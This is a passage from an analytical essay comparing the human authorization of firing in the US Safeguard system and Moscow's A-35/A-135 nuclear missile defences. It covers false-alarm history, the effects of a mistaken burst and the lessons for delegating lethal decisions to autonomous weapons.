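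Bundy traced the distinction to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was "a very much less serious matter" when the explosion would hit only military forces. The Killian panel had similarly expected small warheads at high altitude to do little harm to people on the ground, and thought the added radioactivity would be "of no consequence at all". In July 1957 five Air Force officers volunteered to stand in the Nevada desert while a Genie, a small nuclear rocket carried by fighters, exploded 18,000 feet above them.

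This reasoning is weaker for Moscow. The Genie's yield was 1.5 kilotons, and it exploded about 5.5 kilometres above the officers. The 53T6 can intercept at roughly the same height, and by most accounts its charge is nearly seven times as powerful. There could also be dozens of explosions. A Soviet leader who accepted Eisenhower's principle might still have wanted to decide personally whether to allow explosions that low over his capital.

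American officers defending against bombers could also have a pilot look at the target before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Bright reports that the first fighter to meet an unidentified aircraft had to carry conventional weapons, and that fighters with nuclear weapons came behind it. Missile defence crews lack this safeguard because no pilot can fly alongside a warhead to identify it.

Leaders could also take some of the authority back. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the rules for Florida allowed only conventional weapons. General John Gerhart, head of the joint American and Canadian air defence command, asked whether this overrode his advance authority. The Joint Chiefs confirmed that the restriction applied unless events elsewhere indicated a wider attack. Gerhart had warned them that most units with the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile had no conventional warheads,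 and a later check found only two at each of 34 sites. The restriction was workable because the battalion bound for Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles. If the 53T6 has only a nuclear charge, Russian leaders cannot limit it to conventional warheads, and withholding permission to fire it would leave Moscow undefended.

Public statements were a poor guide to these rules. On 16 September 1964, during an election campaign, Johnson said that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, Bundy told him privately that this was inaccurate and could lead to accusations of deception, but Johnson did not correct it. Russia's 2024 policy likewise names only the President as the decision-maker on nuclear use. The American example is a good reason not to treat this published rule as proof that Russia has no secret exception, though it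 does not suggest that one exists.

Bright believes that the government withdrew the air defence authority in about 1976, by which time it had retired most of the weapons.

### How Safeguard ran an engagement

Safeguard, the American missile defence of the mid-1970s, is a closer parallel to the Moscow systems. It had two types of nuclear-armed interceptor, Spartan for targets in space and Sprint for targets in the atmosphere. The government began the programme in March 1969 to protect silos of Minuteman intercontinental missiles, and planned up to twelve sites. After the ABM Treaty it completed only one, in North Dakota. The system also had a command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

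Bell Laboratories led the design, and the chapter *Safeguard System* in its project history describes an engagement that began at a long-range radar facing the expected direction of attack. Computers there selected the threatening objects and sent their trajectories to the Missile Direction Center, which had its own four-sided radar. The centre's computers tracked and classified the targets, planned the intercepts, and launched and guided the missiles. They had to send the radar new commands every few milliseconds, which no officer could have done by hand.

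The designers automated every tactical function that was feasible and worth the cost to automate. Officers could intervene, but their actions, "except for system release, are not a sequential link in its operation". The system therefore required human action only once, for release. The history calls man "a controller rather than an operator". No known Russian document describes the human role in the Moscow systems as directly.

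Authority to release nuclear weapons came from the President. According to another chapter, *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, officers at the air defence commander's operations centre in Cheyenne Mountain then used two special controllers to enter a coded message called the Nuclear Employment Authority. The message went to Safeguard's command centre, also inside the mountain, and on to North Dakota. The command centre's computer accepted it only through one dedicated hardware connection and had a separate program to handle it. An officer at an ordinary console therefore probably could not have released the weapons, by mistake or on purpose.

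After release, the centre's commander could still hold fire on all Spartans or block nuclear enabling. For a single target, he could order the system to hold fire, stop an engagement or force an intercept. The Tactical Director could control the launch and burst of individual missiles, which apparently included preventing an explosion after launch. A person thus had to authorise the release of the whole system, but it could then engage each target without further approval while officers supervised.

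The power to stop a single intercept was probably more useful with Spartan than with Sprint. Sprint had to launch late and reach its target quickly, so an officer would have had little time to stop it, much as with the 53T6. He would also have been giving the order from Colorado. Some of the centre's orders took effect automatically in North Dakota, while others needed an officer there to carry them out, and it is unclear which orders were which.

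The computer at the Colorado command centre had no backup processor. Its designers accepted this because the computer did not control the radars or the missiles in flight, and a breakdown would not much weaken the defence. But a breakdown just after release could have left the North Dakota site firing automatically when the command centre had lost its electronic controls for holding fire. Officers in North Dakota had their own consoles and could presumably have intervened.

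### Could a president decide in time?

When Congress debated Safeguard in 1969, some critics doubted that a president could decide to use it in time. If they were right, he would have to give permission before an attack, and officers or computers would decide when to fire.

The time available for a decision depends largely on where the missile came from. Early warning of an intercontinental missile from the Soviet Union would give a president some minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner, and from a direction that Safeguard's long-range radar did not cover. The four-sided Missile Site Radar covered every direction but detected small targets only at several hundred nautical miles. If it first detected a warhead at 500 nautical miles (926 kilometres), the warhead would arrive in just under four minutes at 4 kilometres per second, a reasonable speed for a shorter-range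 missile, or in a little over two minutes at 7 kilometres per second. Both the decision and the interceptor's flight would have to fit into that time.

The designers knew about this problem, so they had the command centre collect warnings from sensors outside Safeguard to let the system respond to missiles from submarines. Those warnings would have given more time, provided that the sensors worked and someone could reach the President. The critics therefore had a strong case about submarines, but a much weaker one about the Soviet intercontinental missiles that Safeguard was mainly meant to stop.

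Under Safeguard's release procedure, officers in Cheyenne Mountain could enter the code only after receiving presidential authority. But a president might have given that authority by telephone during the attack or in a standing order years before, so the procedure does not settle the argument. According to Bundy's 1964 summary, commanders could already act alone against a nuclear attack through "air and space", although the United States had no missile defence in service at the time. It is unclear whether that permission still applied in 1975. If it did, the commander might not have needed to call anyone.

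The arrangement also didn't last long enough to reveal much in practice. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* dates Safeguard's initial operational capability to April 1975. An exercise that August confirmed the command links from Cheyenne Mountain to North Dakota, and contractors installed the last of the 100 interceptors the same month. The Army shut the site down in February 1976.

### A law that required a human decision

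Congress later passed a law requiring a human decision to fire, but only for weapons that could destroy missiles soon after launch. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was studying such weapons, some of them in space, in the 1980s. The defence authorization act for fiscal years 1988 and 1989 barred federal agencies from developing command systems that would let these weapons open fire without an affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority.

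The provision covered strategic defences that attack missiles in the boost phase, while the engines are still burning, or in the post-boost phase, while the last stage is releasing the warheads. Systems like Safeguard and the A-135 attack warheads later in flight, so the provision would not have covered them. The United States could have built a system as automatic as the most automatic version of the A-135 described by any source without breaking the rule.

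Time is shortest in the boost phase. A National Academies study of missile defence concludes that the commander on the spot would need advance authorization to launch as soon as the missile was detected. This fits the 1988–89 provision if the commander then makes the decision himself. It is less clear whether an order switching the weapons to automatic firing for the next hour would also have satisfied the provision. "An appropriate level of authority" need not mean the President, and one decision could cover many targets. The order for combat mode in Moscow has the same ambiguity.

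For decades the rule had little practical effect. As of 2022 no American boost-phase defence had got past development, according to CSIS's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2022). Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's missile defence programme, makes the rule more relevant because its plans include space-based interceptors that would attack missiles in the boost phase.

It is uncertain whether the provision is still in force in 2026. In December 2024 Congress moved much of the law on missile defence into a new chapter of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, and repealed several older provisions. The new chapter's opening policy section calls for defences against missiles "in all phases of flight" and does not mention a human decision. This omission does not repeal the provision, because parts of old defence acts often stay in force as notes to the Code.

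The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 then changed the national policy to match Golden Dome. Federal Budget IQ's *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* lists two related provisions, one requiring a report on the programme and the other banning privatized or subscription-based interception. The ban has some bearing on who may fire, but as summarized there, none of these changes affects whether a person must approve a launch.

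A Senate bill on Golden Dome called for command and control "with a clear human chain of command", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to improve the missile defense capabilities of the United States*. This is weaker than the older wording, because a chain of command can identify the responsible officer without requiring him to approve a shot.

### The four points of authorization compared

Safeguard is the best American system to compare with Moscow's because it had the same task and similar weapons. The Moscow column includes estimates and reported remarks.

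| Point of authorization | Safeguard | Moscow | Unknown for Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the warheads | Nuclear-armed interceptors stood in their cells ready for launch | The A-35's launchers held dummy weights; analysts think the A-135's warheads are normally in storage | Who orders the warheads fitted, and how long it takes |
| Ordering combat mode | The President gave authority, and officers in Cheyenne Mountain entered a release code | Derkach reportedly said that the General Staff authorizes automatic operation | Whether that order includes nuclear release |
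| Consenting to launch | Not needed for each launch after release | Khodarenok says that the system authorizes the launch | Whether an officer must approve the engagement, once or for each target |
| Aborting an interceptor in flight | Officers could stop an engagement and control the burst of individual missiles | No known account describes a control for this | Whether such a control exists, and who may use it |

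Safeguard's crew played a smaller part in each launch than the phrase "presidential control" might suggest, but they could do more to stop one than any Russian account describes for the crews of Moscow's systems.

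## What an automatic engagement could get wrong

Any missile defence can fire at something harmless or let a real warhead through. Reducing one risk usually increases the other, as Tyurin found with the A-35's radars. Arbatov, Belous and colleagues (2001), writing at a Moscow research institute, add that in a crisis the operators of a warning system may set it to report weaker signals, which produces more false alarms. Crews would also fit nuclear charges to Moscow's interceptors in a crisis, which would make those false alarms more dangerous.

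### The record of false alarms

The fullest recent survey, Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), lists no case in which the Moscow defence fired at a false target or came close to doing so. Podvig had to rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents about Soviet accidents are public. He is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are now known, but a lesser one inside the missile defence corps could easily be missing.

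Two incidents do involve missile defence. One is the accident of November 1978, when, according to Tyurin's recollections, engineers testing the A-35M's programs let a simulated mass attack reach the air defence forces' main command post. The other is a mistaken news story. On 25 January 1995 an early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and the Interfax news agency, citing a defence ministry source, reported that the missile defence system had intercepted it. Russia had no missile defence in that region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

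The early-warning system has a longer record of false alarms.

| Date | What the system reported | Cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | An attack from China | A commander ran training data to impress a visiting party official | Podvig |
| March 1979 | An American missile | Computers treated a trajectory used for calibration as real | Podvig |
| January 1982 | A missile from the south | An Israeli test launch | Arbatov and colleagues |
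| September 1983 | Several missiles from the United States | Software misread a satellite's signal in difficult light | Podvig |
| June 1985 | A missile from the east | A satellite | Arbatov and colleagues |
| January 1995 | A missile off Norway | A research rocket; Norway's notice apparently never reached the radar crew | Podvig |

The incidents of 1982 and 1985 are the least certain. Arbatov and colleagues cite no source for either, and they attribute the 1985 incident to sunlight reflecting strongly off the satellite, which would not affect a radar.

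In the 1978 case, the alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. If they had been heading for Moscow, there would have been time to call off combat mode before a 53T6 launched, since the 53T6 fires only in about the last half-minute.

### How a false alarm could become a launch

A false warning alone could not cause an intercept. The Don-2N has to steer each 53T6 towards a target, so there must also be a real object in the sky or false data in the radar's own computers. The A-135's checks are not public, so the table is an estimate of what would catch each kind of error, based on how such objects move and what the equipment can measure.

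| Cause | What would probably catch it | How it could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite in orbit | Its calculated path never reaches the ground | The radar has tracked it too briefly to calculate the path well |
| Falling debris | It descends at a much shallower angle than a warhead, and space surveillance may already be following it | A satellite has just broken up, and nobody has catalogued the pieces |
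| Test launch or research rocket | Its predicted landing point is far from Moscow | The missile goes off course |
| Radar fault | Early-warning radars detect nothing | Nobody compares the two, or the missile could have come from a gap in their coverage |
| Test data in the live system | An engineer disconnects the outputs before the test | He forgets, as in November 1978 |
| False early warning | The Don-2N finds no target | It finds a harmless object at the wrong moment |

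Satellites should be the easiest objects to tell from warheads. Ostapenko said in Malashevich's interview that System A was already tracking Soviet and American satellites routinely in the early 1960s. Debris is harder, because some of it comes down at about the speed of a warhead. In 1961 an American radar reported many fast objects heading for the United States, and Strategic Air Command put its forces on alert. Arbatov and colleagues say the objects were fragments of a tank from the launch of an American satellite.

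Test data in the Don-2N's computers may be the most dangerous case, because a convincing simulated target could trigger the launch of a real interceptor. Data from the early-warning system could reveal the error, but only if a person or a program compared it with the Don-2N's data before launch.

Requiring a person to order combat mode guards against all these errors, and so does keeping the nuclear charges in storage. A false early warning is dangerous mainly because it could put the system into combat mode. Firing would then be enabled while the Don-2N searched for warheads, and a piece of debris that it would have ignored an hour earlier might become a target.

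Soviet officers were good at recognizing false alarms. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, officers at all but one recognized the order as a mistake and did not carry it out. In September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, judged that a reported American attack was false. He had a visual picture from the satellites, and it showed no launches. By Ryabikhin's account, designers later removed this kind of picture. Petrov also reasoned that the United States would not attack out of the blue, or begin a war with only a few missiles.

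An officer of the Moscow defence could not safely reason as Petrov did. The accidental launch that his system is supposed to stop would probably also be a single, unexpected missile. If he dismissed every small, unexpected attack as a false alarm, he would dismiss the one attack that his system might be able to defeat. He would need other evidence, such as agreement between several radars, which a computer can check as well as he can. Petrov's case therefore supports human consent in missile defence less strongly than it supports human control of retaliation.

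A person would still help when the computers were working from bad data. An officer might know that engineers were running a test that afternoon, or that Norway had announced a rocket launch, and the computers would have that information only if someone had entered it.

### What one mistaken burst would do

The harm from a mistaken intercept depends on the size of the charge and the height at which it explodes. Published figures for the A-350's charge go as high as two or three megatons, and it was meant to explode above the atmosphere, perhaps 120 kilometres up. The 53T6's charge of about 10 kilotons would explode at 5 to 30 kilometres. The A-350 case is hypothetical, since the A-35's launchers apparently never held live missiles.

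| Effect | A-350, 2 to 3 megatons at about 120 km | 53T6, about 10 kilotons at 5 to 30 km |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | Danger to the eyes across a wide region | Danger to the eyes; at 5 km, heat close to the level that burns skin |
| Blast | None at ground level | At 5 km, broken windows; danger to nearby aircraft |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Could damage power and telephone lines over hundreds of kilometres | Probably much more local |
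| Radar blackout | Wide and possibly long | Smaller and shorter |
| Fallout | Little nearby; spread thinly over much of the world | Little nearby, because the fireball stays clear of the ground |
| Satellites | Could damage many | Little or no effect |

The estimate of heat from the 53T6 is simple to check. A kiloton is 10¹² calories, so if a third of the explosion's energy leaves as heat and light, as is usual for a burst in the lower atmosphere, 10 kilotons would send out about 3.3 × 10¹² calories. At 5 kilometres, that energy spreads over a sphere of 3.1 × 10¹² square centimetres. Someone directly underneath would receive about one calorie per square centimetre, roughly half of what causes a mild burn on bare skin. At 30 kilometres, the dose would be 36 times smaller.

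Most Muscovites would therefore survive a mistaken 53T6 intercept unhurt, but people in aircraft might not. Airliners cruise at 10 to 12 kilometres, within the 53T6's range of intercept heights, and there would be no warning to clear the sky. A blast within a few kilometres could destroy an airliner, and the flash could blind a pilot who was looking towards it. The flash could also blind drivers, especially at night.

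Of the tests that Emanuelson, an electrical engineer, describes in *Soviet Test 184*, two are closest to a 53T6 burst. In January 1957 a missile carried a 10-kiloton charge to a height of 10.4 kilometres. In September 1961 an anti-aircraft missile carried an 11-kiloton charge to 22.7 kilometres, where its target hung from a balloon about 20 miles from Volgograd. Nobody has published measurements of the electromagnetic pulse from the second test, but Emanuelson thinks it must have been large. That may be true near the burst, but the air absorbs the gamma rays from an explosion at such heights before they spread far, so the strong pulse should cover a much smaller area than one from an explosion in space.

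### The tests above System A

Much more is known about explosions in space, because Soviet scientists set off five nuclear charges along the flight path to Sary-Shagan in a series called Operation K. Two charges of 1.2 kilotons exploded in October 1961, at heights of about 150 and 300 kilometres, and three of 300 kilotons followed in October and November 1962. System A's radars were operating below the explosions, which Ostapenko says were meant to show how nuclear bursts affected radars and communications.

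Moiseenko, then an engineer at the range, watched the 1961 bursts and remembered poisonous green clouds glowing in the western sky. He thought System A's interceptors had carried the nuclear charges. Emanuelson says R-12 ballistic missiles carried them from Kapustin Yar, a range near the Volga. Emanuelson is more likely to be right, because System A's V-1000 made its famous intercept at a height of only 25 kilometres.

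The tests caused blackout by stripping electrons from atoms in the upper air. The free electrons bend and absorb radio waves, so a radar tracking a target through them may lose it or pick up echoes from the electron cloud itself. This helps explain why the experimenters had trouble tracking missiles through the bursts. *Radar Clutter Measurements* (Leadabrand, Baron and colleagues, 1964) reports on the false echoes that radars picked up in the American tests of 1962.

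The test of 22 October 1962, a 300-kiloton explosion 290 kilometres above central Kazakhstan, did the most damage on the ground. Emanuelson reports that it drove currents of 1,500 to 3,400 amperes through a 570-kilometre overhead telephone line, which blew every fuse and set off every surge protector. The explosion also shut down a buried power cable about 1,000 kilometres long and started a fire in the power plant at Karaganda. Some accounts claim that the plant was destroyed, but he could trace this to only one sentence in the notes of a 1995 meeting between Russian and American scientists.

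Long lines are vulnerable because the slow part of the pulse disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives a current through any long conductor. Near Karaganda the field changed by 1,300 nanotesla per minute. In March 1989 a solar storm that changed the field by 480 nanotesla per minute shut down Quebec's power grid in 92 seconds.

An A-350 would have carried seven to ten times the yield of that test and exploded over a far more crowded region. None of the high-altitude tests of 1962 was as powerful as an A-350 warhead. Ляхов (2019), in *Геофизические эффекты высотных ядерных испытаний 1962 года*, counts nine Soviet and American bursts in the upper atmosphere that year, and the largest was about 1.4 megatons by his energy figures.

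A nuclear interception would also damage satellites. The Space Review's *Remembering Starfish Prime* describes an American test in July 1962 that reportedly disabled some of the roughly two dozen satellites then working, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. Particles from the explosion damaged Ariel 1's solar panels and knocked out its timer. A burst at 120 kilometres would probably trap fewer particles in orbit than Starfish Prime did at 400, but there are now thousands of satellites that it could damage.

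### Could Moscow mistake its own interceptor for an attack?

A mistaken burst would be much more dangerous if Russian leaders took it for an enemy warhead. The Soviet retaliation procedure that Podvig describes makes that misreading a serious possibility. After an alarm, the leaders could send a preliminary command that made the missile forces physically able to receive a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation that the attack was real, typically the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

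A 53T6 interceptor meets its target at a height of 30 kilometres or less, when a real warhead would be at most about 11 seconds from the ground. If a false track had started both the alarm and the intercept, the interceptor's nuclear explosion over Moscow would come almost exactly when the leaders were expecting the first warhead to land. The same error would then have produced two pieces of evidence for an attack, the alarm and the explosion.

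Several things make the worst outcome unlikely. The missile defence crew could tell the General Staff that an interceptor had launched, and the General Staff should be expecting explosions if it had authorized automatic operation. Instruments might also show that the burst was too high for an attack on the city. Soviet retaliation was never automatic, and a former official told Podvig that the leaders might not have responded to a single explosion, presuming it was an accident. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union set off two of its 300-kiloton test charges over Kazakhstan, and no known account suggests that its commanders mistook them for American weapons. Unlike a mistaken intercept, though, those tests were planned.

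A larger charge could also have created the conditions for a retaliatory strike. According to Podvig, a reserve command post could order retaliation if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff. A megaton burst above Moscow would be such an explosion and might also cut communications. Soviet officials considered letting the reserve post respond automatically in this situation, but documents show that the idea lacked support and that the system never worked that way, so someone at the post would still have had to decide. A 10-kiloton charge seems much less likely to cut communications so widely.

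Russia's procedure may have changed. Its 2024 policy allows nuclear use on reliable warning of a missile launch, before anything has exploded. If leaders followed that policy, a mistaken intercept would matter less as confirmation of an attack, because they might already have acted on the false alarm that caused it.

### How much the defence could stop

These risks have to be weighed against what the system could achieve. The best evidence of that is the 1985 memo from the Katayev archive, which the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces published in translation.

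| System | Intercontinental missiles | Pershing-2-type missiles | State in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-35M | One, from some directions | Up to 6, from West Germany | On duty |
| A-135 | One or two | Up to 35 | Due for completion in 1987 |
| A-235 | 8 to 12 "complex ballistic targets" | Up to 40 | Due for testing in 1995 |

Podvig thinks the one or two missiles in the A-135's row were probably single warheads surrounded by decoys, not missiles with ten warheads each, though nuclear bursts might have caught a few warheads travelling close together. For the A-35M, "single" probably meant one warhead. This agrees with Ostapenko's account that a 1975 government decision reduced the A-35M's task to intercepting one missile.

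The memo is more credible than most statements about missile defence because it was a secret report to the Soviet leadership, where there was less reason to boast than in a general's newspaper interview. But its figures were still estimates, made before the A-135's main trials, and the system did badly in the first of those, in 1987. The figures also assume two layers of interceptors. Better computers may since have made up for some of what the system lost with the 51T6, but no comparable document covers the system as it stands today.

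Automatic firing would bring almost no benefit against a full American attack. American planners aimed many warheads at Moscow, and stopping one or two would not have saved the city. The Pershing-2 figures were far better, but those missiles no longer exist.

The remaining case is a small attack, which could be an accidental launch, an unauthorized one, or a strike by a country with few missiles. Other measures exist for accidents. A 1971 agreement requires a country that launches a missile by mistake to try to destroy it or make it harmless. Arbatov and colleagues report a Soviet deputy minister's statement that all Soviet intercontinental missiles had devices for destroying them in flight, but these would not protect Moscow from another country's missile. A telephone call from Washington might help more, because a human officer would learn from it that the lone object on his screen was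 real and could give his consent with some confidence.

### Which mistake is worse

The case for automatic firing is stronger than the size of the defence suggests, because an interceptor fired in error does not strike another country. The 53T6 would explode over the Moscow region, probably killing few people or none, whereas a real warhead could kill hundreds of thousands. On those terms, Russia should accept many mistaken intercepts to prevent one successful attack. The argument is weaker for the A-350. An explosion 120 kilometres above Moscow has a line of sight to the ground about 1,200 kilometres away, so the A-350's electromagnetic pulse could have reached Finland and the Baltic states.

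But the comparison should count only cases in which automatic firing changes the result. If an officer would have approved the intercept in time anyway, automation saves nobody. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a real attack that the defence would stop only because it did not wait for consent, and *q* the yearly chance of a mistaken intercept that an officer would have prevented. Automatic firing then saves lives on average if

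*p* × *L* > *q* × (*C* + *r* × *W*)

where *L* is the number of deaths from the real attack, *C* the number from a mistaken burst, *r* the chance that the burst leads to nuclear retaliation, and *W* the number of deaths in the war that follows.

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 500,000, *C* is 50 and *W* is 100 million. If a mistaken burst could never lead to retaliation, automatic firing would be worthwhile even if *q* were nearly 10,000 times *p*. If one mistaken burst in a thousand led to war, *q* could be only about five times *p*. The answer depends almost entirely on whether leaders would recognize that the explosion came from their own interceptor, and very little on the direct harm it caused.

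Nobody can estimate *p* and *q* well, because no country is known to have launched a nuclear-armed missile at another by accident, and Podvig lists no mistaken intercept. For an intercontinental missile, *p* is probably very small, because an officer usually has several minutes to give one consent for the whole attack. But he would have to be awake, at his post and willing to believe his instruments, and the history of false alarms makes it doubtful that he would believe them. Podvig found that Soviet operators thought their warning systems unreliable and tended to attribute strange signals to malfunctions. That habit helped in 1983, but it could also make an officer wait too long when a stray missile really was on its way.

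For today's A-135, it seems better on balance to require one human consent before the first launch. Against an intercontinental missile, this would take little time and would let someone check whether the early-warning radars had also detected the target. The choice would be closer for a missile launched from a submarine near Russia, because even a single consent might come too late.

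## What the case implies for delegating lethal decisions

Governments now discussing autonomous weapons have to settle which engagement decisions people can delegate to a machine, as the designers of Moscow's defences once did. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An A-135 in fully automatic mode would fit that definition, with the order for combat mode counting as activation. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The case concerns delegation rather than machine learning because, as far as outsiders know, the Moscow computers ran fixed algorithms that engineers had written and tested in advance.

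The Moscow case is a weak precedent for either side of the debate. A supporter of automated defence could point out that nobody has recorded a mistaken intercept over Moscow, but even if the A-135 had stood fully armed for all of the 31 years since its combat duty began, that record would rule out only a very dangerous system. If *r* is the yearly chance of a mistaken launch, the chance of 31 years without one is (1 − *r*)³¹, which stays above 5 per cent until *r* reaches about 9 per cent. The record is even weaker evidence if the nuclear charges spent most of those years in storage. An opponent who cites the A-135 as a nuclear weapon already under a machine's control is relying on a single remark by Khodarenok.

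The case is useful for testing three arguments about automated weapons: that missile defence is the acceptable use of machine decisions, that people can keep control by deciding beforehand, and that an officer who has only seconds to approve a launch contributes nothing.

### Why missile defence looks like the easy case

Critics of autonomous weapons tend to object less to machines that shoot down missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, but only to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). An incoming missile is an object, so the machine does not have to tell a soldier from a civilian. Operators have little time to react, and the weapon defends a fixed place whose surroundings they know.

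A defence that aims only at objects can still kill people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A missile defence like Moscow's is less likely to make that mistake, because almost nothing with a crew comes down as fast as a warhead. The exception is a returning crewed spacecraft, which normally lands on an announced schedule.

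With a nuclear interceptor, though, the people at risk are in nearby aircraft or on the ground, and a rule based only on the target does not account for them. A supporter of automation could reasonably reply that the effects of a 10-kiloton burst at a given height can be calculated years ahead, far better than an officer could estimate them in ten seconds. Designers could program the computers not to fire below a minimum height.

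That reply still depends on a person with authority having chosen the limit. It also covers only considerations that stay the same from day to day. A leader might accept one nuclear explosion to stop one stray warhead but refuse thirty explosions against a larger attack that the defence could not stop anyway. The program could include a limit on numbers too, but no public account of the A-135 mentions one.

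The shortage of time supports automating only part of the engagement, since permission to use nuclear charges against an intercontinental attack can come several minutes before the interceptors launch. Governments also create some of the shortage, as Russia did by withdrawing the 51T6. Officials may have had sound reasons for that decision, but they cannot then treat the lack of time as unavoidable.

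Defending a fixed place makes it easier to screen out irrelevant objects, because the Don-2N radar covers the same sky every day and its computers can ignore any object whose path ends far from the defended area. But while a warship can shoot down a missile over open sea, the 53T6 interceptor has to meet its target above or near Moscow. Any nuclear charge it carries would therefore explode over or near the city it is meant to protect.

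The argument is therefore a good case for letting computers choose and time the intercepts, but it does not justify letting them decide that stopping an attack is worth nuclear explosions over a city.

### Deciding before the target appears

People could make that decision beforehand, when they fit the warheads or order combat mode. The table gives estimates of what they could know at each stage of an intercontinental attack.

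| Question | Order to fit the warheads | Order for combat mode | Last half-minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a crisis? | Known | Known | Known |
| Is a missile on its way? | Too early to know | Satellites and early-warning radars report one | The Don-2N is tracking objects |
| Where will it land? | Unknown | Roughly known | Precisely known |
| Which objects are warheads? | Unknown | Mostly unknown | Clearer once the air slows the light decoys |
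| How many interceptors will explode, and how high? | Unknown | Unknown, apart from any limits in the program | Known to the computers a few seconds ahead |
| Are airliners nearby? | Unknown | Known, with some time to divert them | Known, but too late to move them |

The person who orders combat mode can judge whether war is likely, whether the warning is credible and whether stopping the attack is worth exploding nuclear weapons over the capital, which are the questions that most need a political leader. But he cannot know which objects the computers will attack, and once the engagement starts he may have no chance to correct the computers' choices.

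The leader also depends on data that somebody may have tampered with. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), which grew out of a dialogue between American and Russian specialists that began in Moscow in 2019, lists early-warning radars and satellites among the weak points of nuclear systems, because an attacker could spoof their signals to create false signs of an attack. It also lists the channels through which presidents and commanders talk to each other. The combination would be particularly bad for Moscow's defence, because a spoofed warning could prompt the order for combat mode and a broken link could then stop the same leader from cancelling it.

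How long the order lasts may matter as much as who gives it. If false reports arrive at random, once every *T* hours on average, the chance of at least one during *t* hours of combat mode is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). The table gives this chance for the A-35 at its original rate of one false report per 500 hours and at roughly the rate that Tyurin's engineers achieved.

| Combat mode lasts | One false report per 500 hours | One false report per 5,000 hours |
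|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 day | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 week | 29% | 3.3% |

The A-135's rate of false reports is not public, and a false report would not necessarily lead to a launch, but at any plausible rate a week in combat mode would be much riskier than half an hour. A leader who orders combat mode because of a specific warning knows roughly what he is permitting, while one who orders it for a week of crisis is trusting the computers to handle whatever they detect in that time, perhaps while he is asleep. An order that expired unless he renewed it would be much safer, but it is not publicly known whether the Moscow order works that way.

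The order to fit the warheads comes earlier still, when there may be no missile to assess. But leaders have more time for this decision. They can take hours over it, consult other people and send an inspector to check the equipment, and they can refuse without immediately losing the city. If they treat the fitting as routine preparation and put off deciding whether to let the system fire automatically, there may be no later point at which anyone makes that decision.

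Minefields raise a similar problem. An officer who lays mines permits explosions without knowing who will set them off. The A-135 is far more selective than a mine, and its crew can probably switch it off, but in both cases the commander gives permission without having seen the target.

Deciding beforehand therefore gives humans real control over whether the defence may use nuclear weapons, but much weaker control over what it uses them against. This control is strongest when the order covers one identified attack, limits the number of interceptors and soon expires.

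### Approval in a few seconds

The usual objection to filling the gap by requiring an officer to approve each launch is that he would have no time to form an opinion and would press the button because the computer recommended it. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian report on autonomous weapons, describes the danger that operators may come to approve a computer's recommendations automatically, without exercising real control.

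Simple arithmetic shows how much of the objection is right. Let *a* be the chance that the officer answers in time. If he answers, let *g* be the chance that he rejects a false target and *b* the chance that he rejects a real one. Under a consent rule the interceptor launches only if he approves, while under a veto rule it launches unless he objects.

| Rule | Chance of firing at a false target | Chance of firing at a real one |
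|---|---|---|
| No officer | 1 | 1 |
| Veto | 1 − *ag* | 1 − *ab* |
| Consent | *a*(1 − *g*) | *a*(1 − *b*) |

Suppose the operator answers in time 80 per cent of the time, and that when he does, he recognizes half of the false targets and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the real ones. With a veto, the system would fire at 60 per cent of false targets and 96 per cent of real ones. With a consent rule, it would fire at 40 per cent of false targets and 76 per cent of real ones.

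Changing from a veto to consent lowers both figures by 1 − *a*, the chance that the officer does not answer. This reduction involves no judgement, because his silence stops real and mistaken intercepts alike. His judgement contributes only if he rejects false targets more often than real ones, so that *g* is larger than *b*. Anyone who believes that an officer adds nothing in a few seconds is in effect claiming that *g* and *b* are equal.

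The time available may well be too short for an officer to make a fine distinction. He cannot tell a warhead from a heavy decoy when their tracks look similar, and the computer has measured both objects more carefully than he can. Gross errors are easier for him to catch. He might already know that a test is under way, or see hundreds of incoming missiles on his screen when the early-warning system reports none. He can use this information quickly because he has most of it before the computer prompts him.

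The equipment also affects the result. If the officer's screen shows only the track the computer has already accepted, he has little reason to reject it, however carefully he looks. A separate display of the early-warning data would give him something to compare it with. Training matters too, because an officer who has approved every target in a hundred exercises will probably approve the next one.

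So the objection is persuasive against approving each target in the last seconds, but much less so against a single veto or consent for the whole attack. When the officer has several minutes to answer, *a* approaches 1, and requiring consent weakens the defence very little. The officer would still rely on the programmers for everything that followed. According to Prompt Media, the UN's position is that states and the people involved remain responsible, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Blaming the officer alone for a choice he could not check would be unfair and would understate the responsibility of the people who wrote and approved the program.

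### The American exception for supervised defences

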